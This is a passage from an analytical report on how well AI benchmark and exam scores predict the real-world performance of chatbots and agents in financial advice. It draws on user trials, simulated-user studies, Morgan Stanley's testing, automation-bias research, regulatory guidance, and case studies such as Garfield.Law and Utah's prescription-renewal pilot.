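The transcripts help to explain the fall from 95% to under 35%. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, which accounts for roughly 26 points of the drop. The other 34 or more points came from participants whose answers left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned.

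Missing information explains part of the first loss. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary facts. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

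The second loss occurred because participants had to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

The models' scores on exam questions would not have predicted this. The researchers gave the models 236 licensing exam questions on the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. A high score on CFP exam questions could be just as poor a predictor of how well a chatbot helps clients, though nobody appears to have run an equivalent trial in finance.

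The data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are far behind current ones. No replication with newer models appears to be public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, but it did not involve a trial with users. Newer models might help people more, but they would have to ask better questions and make the most important suggestion harder to miss. Knowing more about these conditions would not be enough, because the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full description. The participants were also healthy people acting out a story, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to read carefully.

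### Questions that start from a mistake

Some clients give all the relevant information but believe something false. For example, a client who thinks that a share must recover after a big fall may ask which fallen share to buy. A task battery is more likely to include a question about whether the belief is true, which makes the mistake much easier to address.

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) studied conversations about misconceptions in three preregistered experiments. When they instructed a chatbot to correct a participant's misconception, belief in it fell 49 points more, on a scale from −100 to 100, than it did among people who did an unrelated task. In another experiment, the correction was still detectable ten days later. The chatbot was less persuasive when it pitched its arguments below the participant's level of financial knowledge.

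A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception did not change people's belief in it on average. But 27.6% of the people who talked to it believed the misconception more strongly afterward, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. Writing down reasons for the belief also strengthened it, though in fewer people. One likely reason for the chatbot's effect is that GPT-4o was inconsistent. When the researchers asked it repeatedly about the same misconceptions, it sometimes said they were true.

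These experiments measured beliefs rather than investments, but they suggest that a firm should test its agent on requests that assume something false and check whether the agent challenges the assumption without being told to.

### Do people prefer the better adviser?

Clients can ignore bad advice if they recognise it. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can, using 64 people at a university and a small 2024 model, Llama-3.1 8B. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wants a steady income. The chatbot first had to work out the investor's three main preferences.

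The chatbots identified 70% of the investors' preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert. They nearly matched the expert on two of the three investors, but on the third, a risk-taker, they identified only 53%, compared with the expert's 89%. Some participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" stocks, and the model sometimes invented preferences.

Participants then discussed four companies with the chatbot and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), where 0 means no relation. The average was 0.11 when the chatbot had no information about the investor, 0.48 when it had correctly identified most of the investor's preferences, and −0.23 when it hadn't.

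Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a chatbot with the wrong preferences steers people towards the wrong investments. That is plausible, but the averages imply that the chatbot had the wrong preferences in only about seven sessions. Seven people ranking the companies at random would average −0.23 or lower about 15% of the time. The benefit of correct preferences is better supported, because the improvement from 0.11 to 0.48 was statistically significant. Yet participants rated the chatbots with and without personal information similarly for trust and usefulness. The only clear difference was that they thought the personalised one gave them more of the knowledge they needed.

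Other participants compared two personalities. The "extroverted" chatbot was cheerful and tended to overlook serious drawbacks, while the "conscientious" one was more balanced and sounded less certain. People were more willing to use the extroverted one (5.5 out of 7, against 4.9), although their rankings were closer to the expert's with the conscientious one (0.26 against 0.12). So they may have preferred the chatbot that helped them less, but with about 30 rankings for each, the difference of 0.14 could easily be chance.

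A small medical study with newer models had a similar result. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors found clear differences in quality between the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

People's opinions of an adviser may not predict how they act. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. Satisfaction surveys therefore can't replace examining the advice and what clients did with it.

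### Can a language model stand in for the user?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user, as in τ-bench. The Oxford researchers tested this method by repeating their trial with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

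The simulated patients were also far too uniform. Each of the 30 combinations of illness and chatbot had ten simulated patients, and in 26 combinations either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. The simulation did not help predict the cases in which real people would fail to name a condition, and it only weakly predicted where they would choose the wrong care. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public launch.

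*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative than people. They gave complete information early, rarely expressed uncertainty, and changed course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The simulated customers also gave the agents better ratings.

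Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulated users resemble real ones into a score out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and special training does not reliably solve the problem. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes simulators trained on real conversations that exposed weaknesses in assistants that more cooperative simulators had not. But the four specially trained models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison scored 47 to 67.

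*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Testing with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a firm that relied on simulated users could miss problems that affect only some of its clients.

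None of these comparisons involved financial advice. Simulated clients are still an easy way to find faults, since an agent that ignores a debt when a cooperative simulated client volunteers it will probably do no better with a real client. Before a firm uses simulated clients to estimate how often its agent fails, it could have 60 people play the same client stories and count how many mention the car loan without being asked. If 24 of the 60 do, the 95% interval for the true share is about 29% to 53%. A simulation in which 90% of clients mention the loan would then make the agent's job much too easy.

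## Trials in firms, supervision and what regulators ask to see

Once a firm deploys an agent, it can find out how often the agent fails by counting the errors in its own files, so it no longer needs to test with invented clients. Firms seldom publish those counts. They usually publish how many employees use a tool and how much time it seems to save, but neither figure shows how many mistakes reach clients.

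### How Morgan Stanley tested its assistant

Morgan Stanley, an American bank with a large wealth-management business, has described its testing in unusual detail. Its chatbot answers advisers' questions using the bank's own procedures and research. Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's work on generative AI, explained how her team built it in an interview, *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (Mishra, 2025).

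The bank's earlier virtual assistants relied on 10,000 prepared answers, which took years to write and covered only 10 to 20% of what employees asked. In 2022 Elliott's team gave an early GPT model the underlying documents instead. Its answers about how to open an account looked good, but the team included no advisers and could not tell whether a missing step was critical. The team then asked advisers and support staff to try the tool and sort the bad answers into types, such as inaccurate, incomplete or invented. Many of the problems came from the document search, not the language model.

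The team then gave the assistant and human experts the same 25 questions and an hour to answer them. Only the assistant finished, and Elliott says its answers were much better. The result persuaded managers and risk staff to continue. But a time limit favours software, and Elliott doesn't say how many answers were right or whether the graders knew which came from the assistant. Even if it had answered all 25 correctly, its true failure rate could still be 11%.

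A nine-month pilot followed, in which the team chose 500 questions and reran them whenever it changed the search rules or the instructions. It was willing to release the tool once about 80% of answers were consistently good. With 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to detect a change that badly damages the system.

Elliott defends the 80% standard by pointing out that people make mistakes too, and that employees can judge a doubtful answer as they would judge a web page. She would want more consistent accuracy from a tool that clients used directly, which the bank had not launched by September 2025. So the standard applies to one role, with a trained adviser between the tool and the client. But advisers often ask the assistant something because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice an omission, just as Elliott's team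 could not see what was missing from the steps for opening an account.

After launch, reviewers graded the answers to around 100 employee questions a day for accuracy, completeness and choice of source. If 80% of answers are good, the daily sample will usually contain between 72 and 88 good ones. A drop to 60% would be obvious at once, but a drop to 77% would take about a month to confirm. A serious error that affects one answer in 1,000 would appear in the sample about once every ten working days. The bank also uses model judges, which can grade thousands of answers. Elliott considers them comparable to the human graders but gives no rate of agreement.

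In 2025 the bank had not decided how to evaluate agents that take actions. Elliott compared them to employees, who need supervision and limited powers. She wanted a register of each agent's purpose and credentials, and expected people to approve many of the agents' decisions at first.

### Outcomes, adoption figures and forecasts

Most of the other published figures on Morgan Stanley's tools come from *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, a case study by OpenAI, which supplied the model, and these figures are different kinds of evidence.

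| Reported figure or statement | Kind of evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Over 98% of adviser teams use the assistant | Adoption | How often they use it and how often it is wrong |
| Access to documents rose from 20% to 80% | Performance, without a definition | Whether the answers were correct |
| Client follow-ups take hours instead of days | An executive's statement | How many contain errors |
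| The assistant beat experts on 25 questions | A small test before launch | The share of correct answers |
| Advisers may be able to serve three times as many clients | Forecast | Whether the quality of advice would hold up |

InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley's Open AI-powered solution for advisors has expanded* (2024) had already reported the 98% figure in June 2024, nine months after the full rollout. The figure shows that advisers find the assistant useful enough to open. But OpenAI does not define active use, so a team of five could count as a user if one member asked a question.

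The bank's second tool, Debrief, turns recordings of client meetings into notes and draft emails, which advisers check before finalising. OpenAI describes tests of whether it captured the agreed actions without adding errors, but gives no results. Celent's *AI @ Morgan Stanley Debrief* (2025) announced an award for the tool, based on information from the bank, but an award does not show how often the notes contain errors. If the notes omit a £7,200 car loan that a client mentioned, the adviser who attended the meeting may spot the omission, but a colleague who reads the notes a year later cannot.

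Vince Lumia, who heads client segments in the bank's wealth division, made the forecast about client numbers. He also thinks AI could one day be the main source of advice for clients with moderate wealth (Shaw, 2026, *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia*). If each adviser had three times as many clients and worked the same hours, the time per client would fall by two-thirds. Advisers now spend some of that time drafting, which AI can take over, but they also spend some of it checking.

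Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reports that large American banks are using agents for work in trading, treasury and wealth management. None of these banks appears to have published the rate of material errors in its client files before and after it began using agents this way.

The best-known reversals in finance are in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 staff. In 2025 its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 redundancies that it had linked to a new voice bot. The bank had said the bot was reducing calls, but the staff union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. Both companies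 kept using AI but reversed staffing decisions after relying on measures of volume. Neither case shows how an agent would perform in financial advice.

### When a better agent lets more errors through

Suppose a firm's agent prepares 10,000 client packs a year, each with a net worth snapshot and meeting notes, and 5% contain a material error. Reviewers check every pack and catch 80% of the errors. The firm later buys a more accurate agent, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only half of its errors.

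| | Earlier agent | More accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packs with a material error | 500 (5%) | 300 (3%) |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 400 (80%) | 150 (50%) |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 150 |

The new agent makes 40% fewer errors, but 50% more errors reach clients and advisers. To keep the number that get through at 100, reviewers would have to catch at least 200 of the 300 errors, or two-thirds. A developer's benchmark could correctly predict the fall in the error rate from 5% to 3% and still mislead the firm about how many errors would get through.

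Research on other professions suggests that such a fall is realistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones classified about 20% correctly, and even the most experienced managed just over 45%.

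Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested how an AI's accuracy affects the people using it. Among 181 recruiters, those who had a better AI assessed job applications less accurately than those who had a worse one, apparently because they put in less effort. Neither experiment gives an error-detection rate that an advice firm can apply to its own reviewers, because client packs differ from scans and job applications, and a firm can give its reviewers source documents and a checklist.

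The firm can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by planting some. It could take 200 packs over the year, change a figure or delete a debt in each, and record how many the reviewers notice. If they catch 160, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 74% to 85%. If they catch 100, it is about 43% to 57%, so the firm would clearly see a drop from 80% to 50%. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, and someone must correct any that the reviewers miss before a client sees the pack.

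Rechecking approved packs is less informative at this scale, because among 500 approved packs a second reviewer would expect to find five errors from the earlier agent and seven or eight from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. But rechecking can reveal types of error that nobody thought to plant, so a firm has reason to do both.

### What financial regulators ask for

In their documents, regulators mostly ask how a firm controls its own systems. When it launched its live testing programme, the FCA (2025) said it would rely on existing frameworks to avoid extra AI regulation. The most important of these for advice are the suitability rules and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

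The programme, AI Live Testing, is for firms that are past the experimental phase. The FCA has a separate "sandbox" for firms still experimenting. Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, provides technical evidence for the programme. Firms, academics, civil society and testing experts sent 67 responses to the FCA's proposal (FCA, 2025). A second group of firms began testing in April 2026, and the FCA (2026) expects them to finish by the end of the year. It planned a report on good and poor practice for late 2026. It plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so the programme's results cannot yet show how well pre-launch scores predict what happens after launch.

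In his July 2026 review, Mills concludes that the existing framework still works when AI supports a person's decision. He sees more strain on it when people only approve the AI's actions or watch the results. A firm must be able to show that customers understand what they agree to, which is difficult if an agent makes thousands of small decisions after a single consent. The rule that makes named senior managers accountable would remain, but Mills wants the FCA to clarify how it applies to more autonomous systems.

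FINRA, the American broker regulator, published its most recent annual oversight report on 9 December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, the report sets out expectations for governing, testing and monitoring generative AI and discusses the risks of agents for the first time. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct the decision. General-purpose agents may also lack the specialist knowledge a task requires. A task battery can test for some of these risks, but the firm has to supply the record of who approved what.

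FINRA's report does not create a separate licence for agents. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later FINRA publication on how member firms use agents, says that it adds no new requirements and that existing rules apply whatever the technology.

American banks have less specific guidance for agents than they might expect. For 15 years they followed SR 11-7 when checking the models they used for decisions such as lending. The checks it set out included comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, which is close to a test of predictive validity. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The two other federal banking agencies issued the same text, the OCC through its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

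The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as noted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). Banks can still choose to apply its principles to these systems, and they remain subject to other laws on safety and consumer protection. The agencies planned to ask the industry for information on these systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Until they issue something more specific, a bank could have to follow detailed guidance for an old statistical model that scores loan applications but not for an agent that reads the same applications and drafts the decisions.

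By contrast, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists October 2027 as the start date for the parts on oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for those on staff capability and controls over a system's life cycle.

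MAS had consulted on a draft between November 2025 and the end of January 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025). According to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*, the draft's life-cycle controls would require firms to have ways to detect changes in a system's behaviour and to switch it off. Firms would also have to decide which updates are significant enough to require new validation. If the final version keeps this approach, a firm that replaces the model behind its agent could not simply reuse the old model's test results.

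None of these documents appears to set a pass mark on a public benchmark or accept a benchmark score as sufficient evidence that an agent is fit for use. A regulated firm can still use scores to reject weak models and include them in its records alongside tests on its own files. But it would also have to explain how the tasks resemble its work, what has changed since the test, and how staff will detect and correct errors.

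### Do general-purpose chatbots give regulated advice?

These requirements apply only to firms that a regulator supervises. In Britain, a business needs FCA authorisation if it carries out a specified activity, such as advising on investments, "by way of business". The regulatory perimeter is the boundary of what needs authorisation. Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives information or narrows the options. Authorised firms can also offer targeted support, suggestions designed for a group of people with common characteristics.

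Suppose a client with a £142,000 pension asks a chatbot whether to move it to a cheaper fund. It could answer in at least three ways:

- It explains how charges reduce returns and how to compare them, which is guidance.
- It says that people of a similar age with similar pensions should consider a cheaper fund, which resembles targeted support.
- It tells the client to move the £142,000 to a named fund because of her age, debts and plans, which resembles a personal recommendation.

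A chatbot can give all three answers within a few minutes. An authorised firm that gave the third answer would have to follow the suitability rules. The FCA says users of general-purpose tools are not receiving regulated advice, but Fatchett and other critics doubt that this is true of every conversation.

The case for the FCA's position is that the provider sells a general tool, which also writes code and recipes, and does not present itself as a financial adviser. The user decides what to ask and how much to disclose. Critics can reply that British law regulates activities no matter who carries them out, even, as Mills points out, a dentist. A company that charges a monthly subscription for a tool that recommends investments may appear to be giving advice by way of business, even if most subscribers want something else. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as running an advice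 business and partly on whether software that answers a user's question is making a recommendation on the provider's behalf.

People also disagree about what the law should be. Regulated firms told Mills that they are at a disadvantage because they cannot offer the kind of personal support that unregulated chatbots already give. Consumers may also wrongly assume that they can claim compensation. However, Mills thinks general-purpose tools could help people who cannot get traditional advice. If every provider needed authorisation, some might block questions about money, and users would lose good answers as well as bad ones.

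One compromise would be to use the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring an activity under rules without requiring full authorisation. The rules could, for example, cover chatbots that earn a fee for directing users to a fund. Mills expects referral fees and paid placement to blur the boundary further. Consumer protection law may already help some users who suffer losses, but the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has said that the effectiveness of this law for AI may need more scrutiny.

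Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing the perimeter within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027. The review would examine how people use chatbots for money matters, what harm results, and how the legal tests apply to conversations. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says that the FCA "will" carry out this review, but Mills left that decision to the FCA's board and executives. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* says the FCA is considering whether it should oversee such tools.

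Trade bodies for wealth managers and investment firms welcomed the proposals, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells behavioural finance software, said that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the advice gap. He wants firms to show, in a form others can audit, how they judge suitability.

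A benchmark cannot settle whether a chatbot falls within the regulatory perimeter. Giving personal recommendations may need authorisation and explaining pension charges may not, however well the chatbot does either. The score could still affect policy, since a regulator has less reason to keep people away from tools that give them good answers.

### Garfield.Law and the authorisation of a firm

Some regulators in law and medicine let AI do professional work under stated conditions. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, its first law firm to provide services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first letters through the small claims process up to trial.

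Before approving the firm, the SRA checked how it would review the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. The SRA also looked at how the firm would deal with invented information. The system cannot propose case law, where language models have often made up sources, and it needs the client's approval before each step. These restrictions narrow the system's role, and a model's bar exam score would be little evidence of whether they work.

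The firm holds the authorisation, not the model. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists the solicitor Philip Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration, so clients can hold a regulated firm and a named person responsible. The licence also covers probate and several other activities unrelated to small debts, so it does not show which tasks the AI has passed.

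The SRA said it would monitor the new model closely after launch. It has since authorised a second firm, LawFairy, according to IBA's *Future of law*. No error rates from Garfield.Law's cases appear to be public. A useful figure would be the share of its claims that courts rejected because of paperwork mistakes, compared with similar claims that people prepared themselves or through an ordinary solicitor.

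### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah's state government has published more about what happened after a launch. In January 2026 it began a 12-month trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, under an agreement that relaxes some rules. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the system covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

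The evidence before launch included the company's own study of urgent-care consultations by video or phone. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five cases and chose a matching treatment plan in 99%, and that these results impressed state officials. But the study measured agreement with clinicians, who can be wrong. The state was also extrapolating from diagnosing new complaints to a different task, deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

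The trial's design partly makes up for this by reducing supervision in steps. Healthesystems describes the first two:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.

A third phase follows. Each month, Doctronic must report to the state the numbers of requests, approvals and refusals, along with the physicians' decisions. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician.

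Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, as TechTarget also reports. Out of 1,000 similar requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and a physician would disagree with about 65 of them. In the first phase, the physician can stop those renewals before the patient receives the drug, but in the second phase the patient may already have it when the physician objects.

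A physician may disagree only because they want a routine blood test first, so a disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error. Agreement doesn't prove safety either. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, which could still mean many injuries for a common drug.

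Doctors' organisations objected to the trial for more basic reasons. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for it to be suspended, complaining that the state had not consulted the board and arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. That answers the concern about clinical judgement for the first phase but not for the later ones. The American College of Physicians (ACP) warned that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, which an AI could miss if it considered only whether the request met the rules.

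The physicians who supplied the 91% figure worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. The errors those reviewers can catch will depend on the information they have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to patients' existing health records. If a reviewer sees only what the patient told the AI, both may approve a renewal because neither knows about a recent abnormal blood test. An adviser who checks an agent's snapshot only against the files the agent used would likewise miss a debt that those files omit.

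## How scores have been used to argue for and against deployment

Utah is collecting results from live use as it reduces supervision, but most people who argue about AI in finance have little evidence beyond test scores. Anyone who cites a score for or against deployment also relies on other premises, and these often affect the conclusion more than the score does.

### ChatGPT and the user's bank account

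On 15 May 2026 OpenAI let American subscribers to Pro, ChatGPT's most expensive consumer plan, connect their bank accounts to the chatbot. It reported scores on its own benchmark of 79 for the default model and 82.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI did not set out a formal argument for the launch, but its announcement contains the premises of one:

- Finance professionals graded answers to hard questions, and the default model scored higher than earlier models.
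- More than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT about money.
- With access to their accounts, it can give them more useful answers.
- It does not replace professional advice, and it cannot make changes to accounts.
- A small first group of users will reveal problems before others get access.

The conclusion is that OpenAI can reasonably offer the product to Pro users now and to everyone later.

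The third premise matters most, because account access was the new feature. The published scores don't test it, since they compare models with each other rather than answers with and without account data. OpenAI's evidence is a pair of replies to the same request for help with saving. Without the user's accounts, ChatGPT suggested that small changes could free up "an extra few hundred dollars/month". With them, it projected savings of about $705, but the spending limits it proposed would save about half of that at most. That is closer to the vaguer estimate it gave without the account data.

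The second premise is stronger. If people already ask ChatGPT about money, the fair comparison is with the answers they get now, which a product can improve on without matching an adviser. The disclaimer is consistent with this lower standard only if users treat the product as a supplement to professional advice. But OpenAI also invites users to plan for big decisions with it, and some of them may have no adviser.

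OpenAI had said it would learn from early use before extending access to Plus, a cheaper plan. It extended access on 25 June, 41 days after the launch, in an update that included no results from the first group. Utah set the number of patients in each of its first two phases in advance, whereas OpenAI named no condition for moving on. Six weeks is long enough to find that some accounts fail to connect, but nobody following the savings plan in OpenAI's example could have finished by then, because it ran from June to August. The relevant score for Plus users is presumably 79, since OpenAI described the higher-scoring model as available to Pro subscribers.

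OpenAI gains subscribers from the launch and may later gain from what they buy. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews personal finance features in ChatGPT Pro* (2026), future versions will be able to submit credit card applications. Grades for written answers are weak evidence that an agent will apply for the right card, so the case for deployment would need new evidence once the agent submits applications, even if the model stays the same.

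### Is an outside exam better evidence?

Origin replied the following week that OpenAI's test was "grading your own homework". A developer can design a test around its model's strengths, and OpenAI had written, run and reported its own test without publishing enough for outsiders to check it. The CFP exam comes from an independent body. Origin concluded that its own 98.3% was reliable evidence and OpenAI's 82.5 was not.

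The criticism of OpenAI is fair, but the conclusion about Origin depends on its test being independent. Origin ran the test and reported the result itself, and it has not said who wrote the 6,000 questions. If CFP Board wrote all of them, that would rule out questions tilted towards Origin's product, but it would not make exam questions resemble the problems clients bring.

Origin's figures also make it less likely that OpenAI designed an easy test. GPT-5 scored 93.8% on the exam-style questions, while the newer GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5 on OpenAI's benchmark. The scales differ, so this comparison is rough, but a developer who wanted a flattering number would have done better with the exam. Origin says the gap is hard to explain unless the tests measure different things, which is probably right. OpenAI's test, which uses difficult personal finance tasks graded by professionals, seems closer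 to what users need, though nobody outside OpenAI can check.

In *ChatGPT Just Launched Personal Finance Features, But…They're Already Late*, Origin says OpenAI's product is about three years behind specialist ones. Origin competes with ChatGPT for the same customers, and the post ends by offering them a first year for $1.

Origin's lead lasted only until August, when SuperMoney (2026), another personal finance company, reported a median of 99.4% for its assistant on 1,000 questions based on CFP Board's list of exam topics. The assistant got 988 of them right in all seven runs. Anyone who chose Origin in May because of its exam score had the same reason to switch in August, although the companies used different questions and neither tested advice to clients. Higher scores from new competitors undermine the claim that one product is best, but not the claim that these products know most of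 the syllabus.

### One benchmark, opposite conclusions

People have used the Finance Agent Benchmark both to promote AI agents and to warn against relying on them. The best score was 46.8%, from which Bigeard and colleagues (2025) concluded that agents needed to improve before firms could rely on them in high-stakes finance. Anthropic told financial firms in *Claude for Financial Services* (July 2025) that Claude 4 models outperformed other leading models on the same benchmark, but it didn't give a score.

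In *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*, Anthropic later cited Claude Sonnet 4.5's top score of 55.3% to promote an Excel add-in. Fintool, which sells AI for financial research, used what appears to be the same result to argue against general AI in *Why General AI Falls Short in Finance*, which compares Claude's 55% with 90% for Fintool's own product.

Anthropic used the score to show how agents compare with each other, while Fintool used it to show how often an agent is right. A ranking can help a bank choose between agents once it has decided to use one, but it can't help the bank decide whether to use one at all, because the best agent available could be right 5% of the time or 95%.

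Anthropic again presented its position on the benchmark to the finance industry at an invitation-only briefing in New York on 5 May 2026 (Halberg, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.7 leads Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark at 64.4%*). Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* introduces ten agent templates and recommends running them on Opus 4.7, which leads the benchmark at 64.37%. Roughly, it argues that Claude is the best model at financial tasks, the templates supply the instructions and data connections, and staff approve the results, so a firm can put Claude on real work "in days rather than months".

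The first weakness is that the benchmark's questions about public company filings resemble perhaps only four of the ten jobs, such as reviewing earnings and building financial models. Other jobs, such as screening customers' identity documents, reconciling ledgers and closing the monthly accounts, depend on a firm's private records, which the benchmark does not include.

The second is the review by staff. Opus 4.7 failed more than a third of the questions, so without review its score would be a reason to keep it away from clients. Whether review makes the agent worth using depends on how long checking takes. Suppose an analyst needs T minutes to answer a question from scratch. With the agent, the analyst checks every answer, spots all the wrong ones and redoes them. If the agent is right with probability p, it saves time as long as

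checking time < p × T

The experts who wrote the benchmark took 16.8 minutes per question. At 64.37% accuracy, the agent saves time if checking an answer takes less than 10.8 minutes. At 46.8%, the limit is 7.9 minutes. So an agent that fails most questions can still be a useful assistant, provided its work is quick to check and the analyst catches the errors. A score for final answers does not measure how long checking would take.

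According to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents*, Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, said the company had also invested in reinforcement learning on finance topics. Such training may well make Claude better at finance, but it also makes evidence from outside the benchmark more important. Lin said that once Claude can do a task, "even if not well", clients' feedback helps to improve it. Early customers are therefore partly testers, which is reasonable if they know this and check its work.

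Anthropic's 2025 announcement cited outside evidence from the chief executive of the insurer AIG, who said that using Claude in underwriting had made reviews more than five times faster in early rollouts and raised data accuracy from 75% to over 90%. Anthropic, the supplier, chose this statement, which doesn't explain how AIG measured accuracy. Still, a comparison of real work before and after adopting a model is closer to what a bank needs to know than the model's place in a ranking.

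The ranking soon changed. Vals AI released version 2 of the benchmark on 12 May, a week after the briefing, and Opus 4.7 scored 51.5% on it. By 9 June, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash first with 57.86%, so a bank that had picked Claude for its rank would have lost that reason within about five weeks.

### What "not ready" means

Bigeard and colleagues stressed that no model had passed 50%, and that firms could not yet deploy agents "autonomously and reliably" in finance. The conclusion is sensible, since banks don't want to publish analysis that is wrong half the time. But 50% has no special significance for an analyst's work, and two models scored above it when every question counted equally, so whether any model passed depended on the weighting.

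Later models have scored above 50% on both the original benchmark and the harder version, but hardly anyone would conclude from a score of 60 or 70% that a firm should let agents work alone. The case against autonomous use depends on how many errors a firm can tolerate rather than on whether scores pass 50%, and for published research the tolerable error rate is far below one in three. Bigeard and colleagues also saw promise in agents that support human analysts, so their "not ready" applies to agents working alone, and it would be a mistake to quote it against agents in every role.

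Press reports tend to omit this limit. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the models as ill-suited to "fully replace human analysts". That is true but a weak warning, because an agent could do most of a junior analyst's weekly work without fully replacing anyone. The site also quoted a statement by Vals AI, which funded the paper, that agents lacked the financial reasoning "needed to truly augment analyst work". That claim goes further than the paper does.

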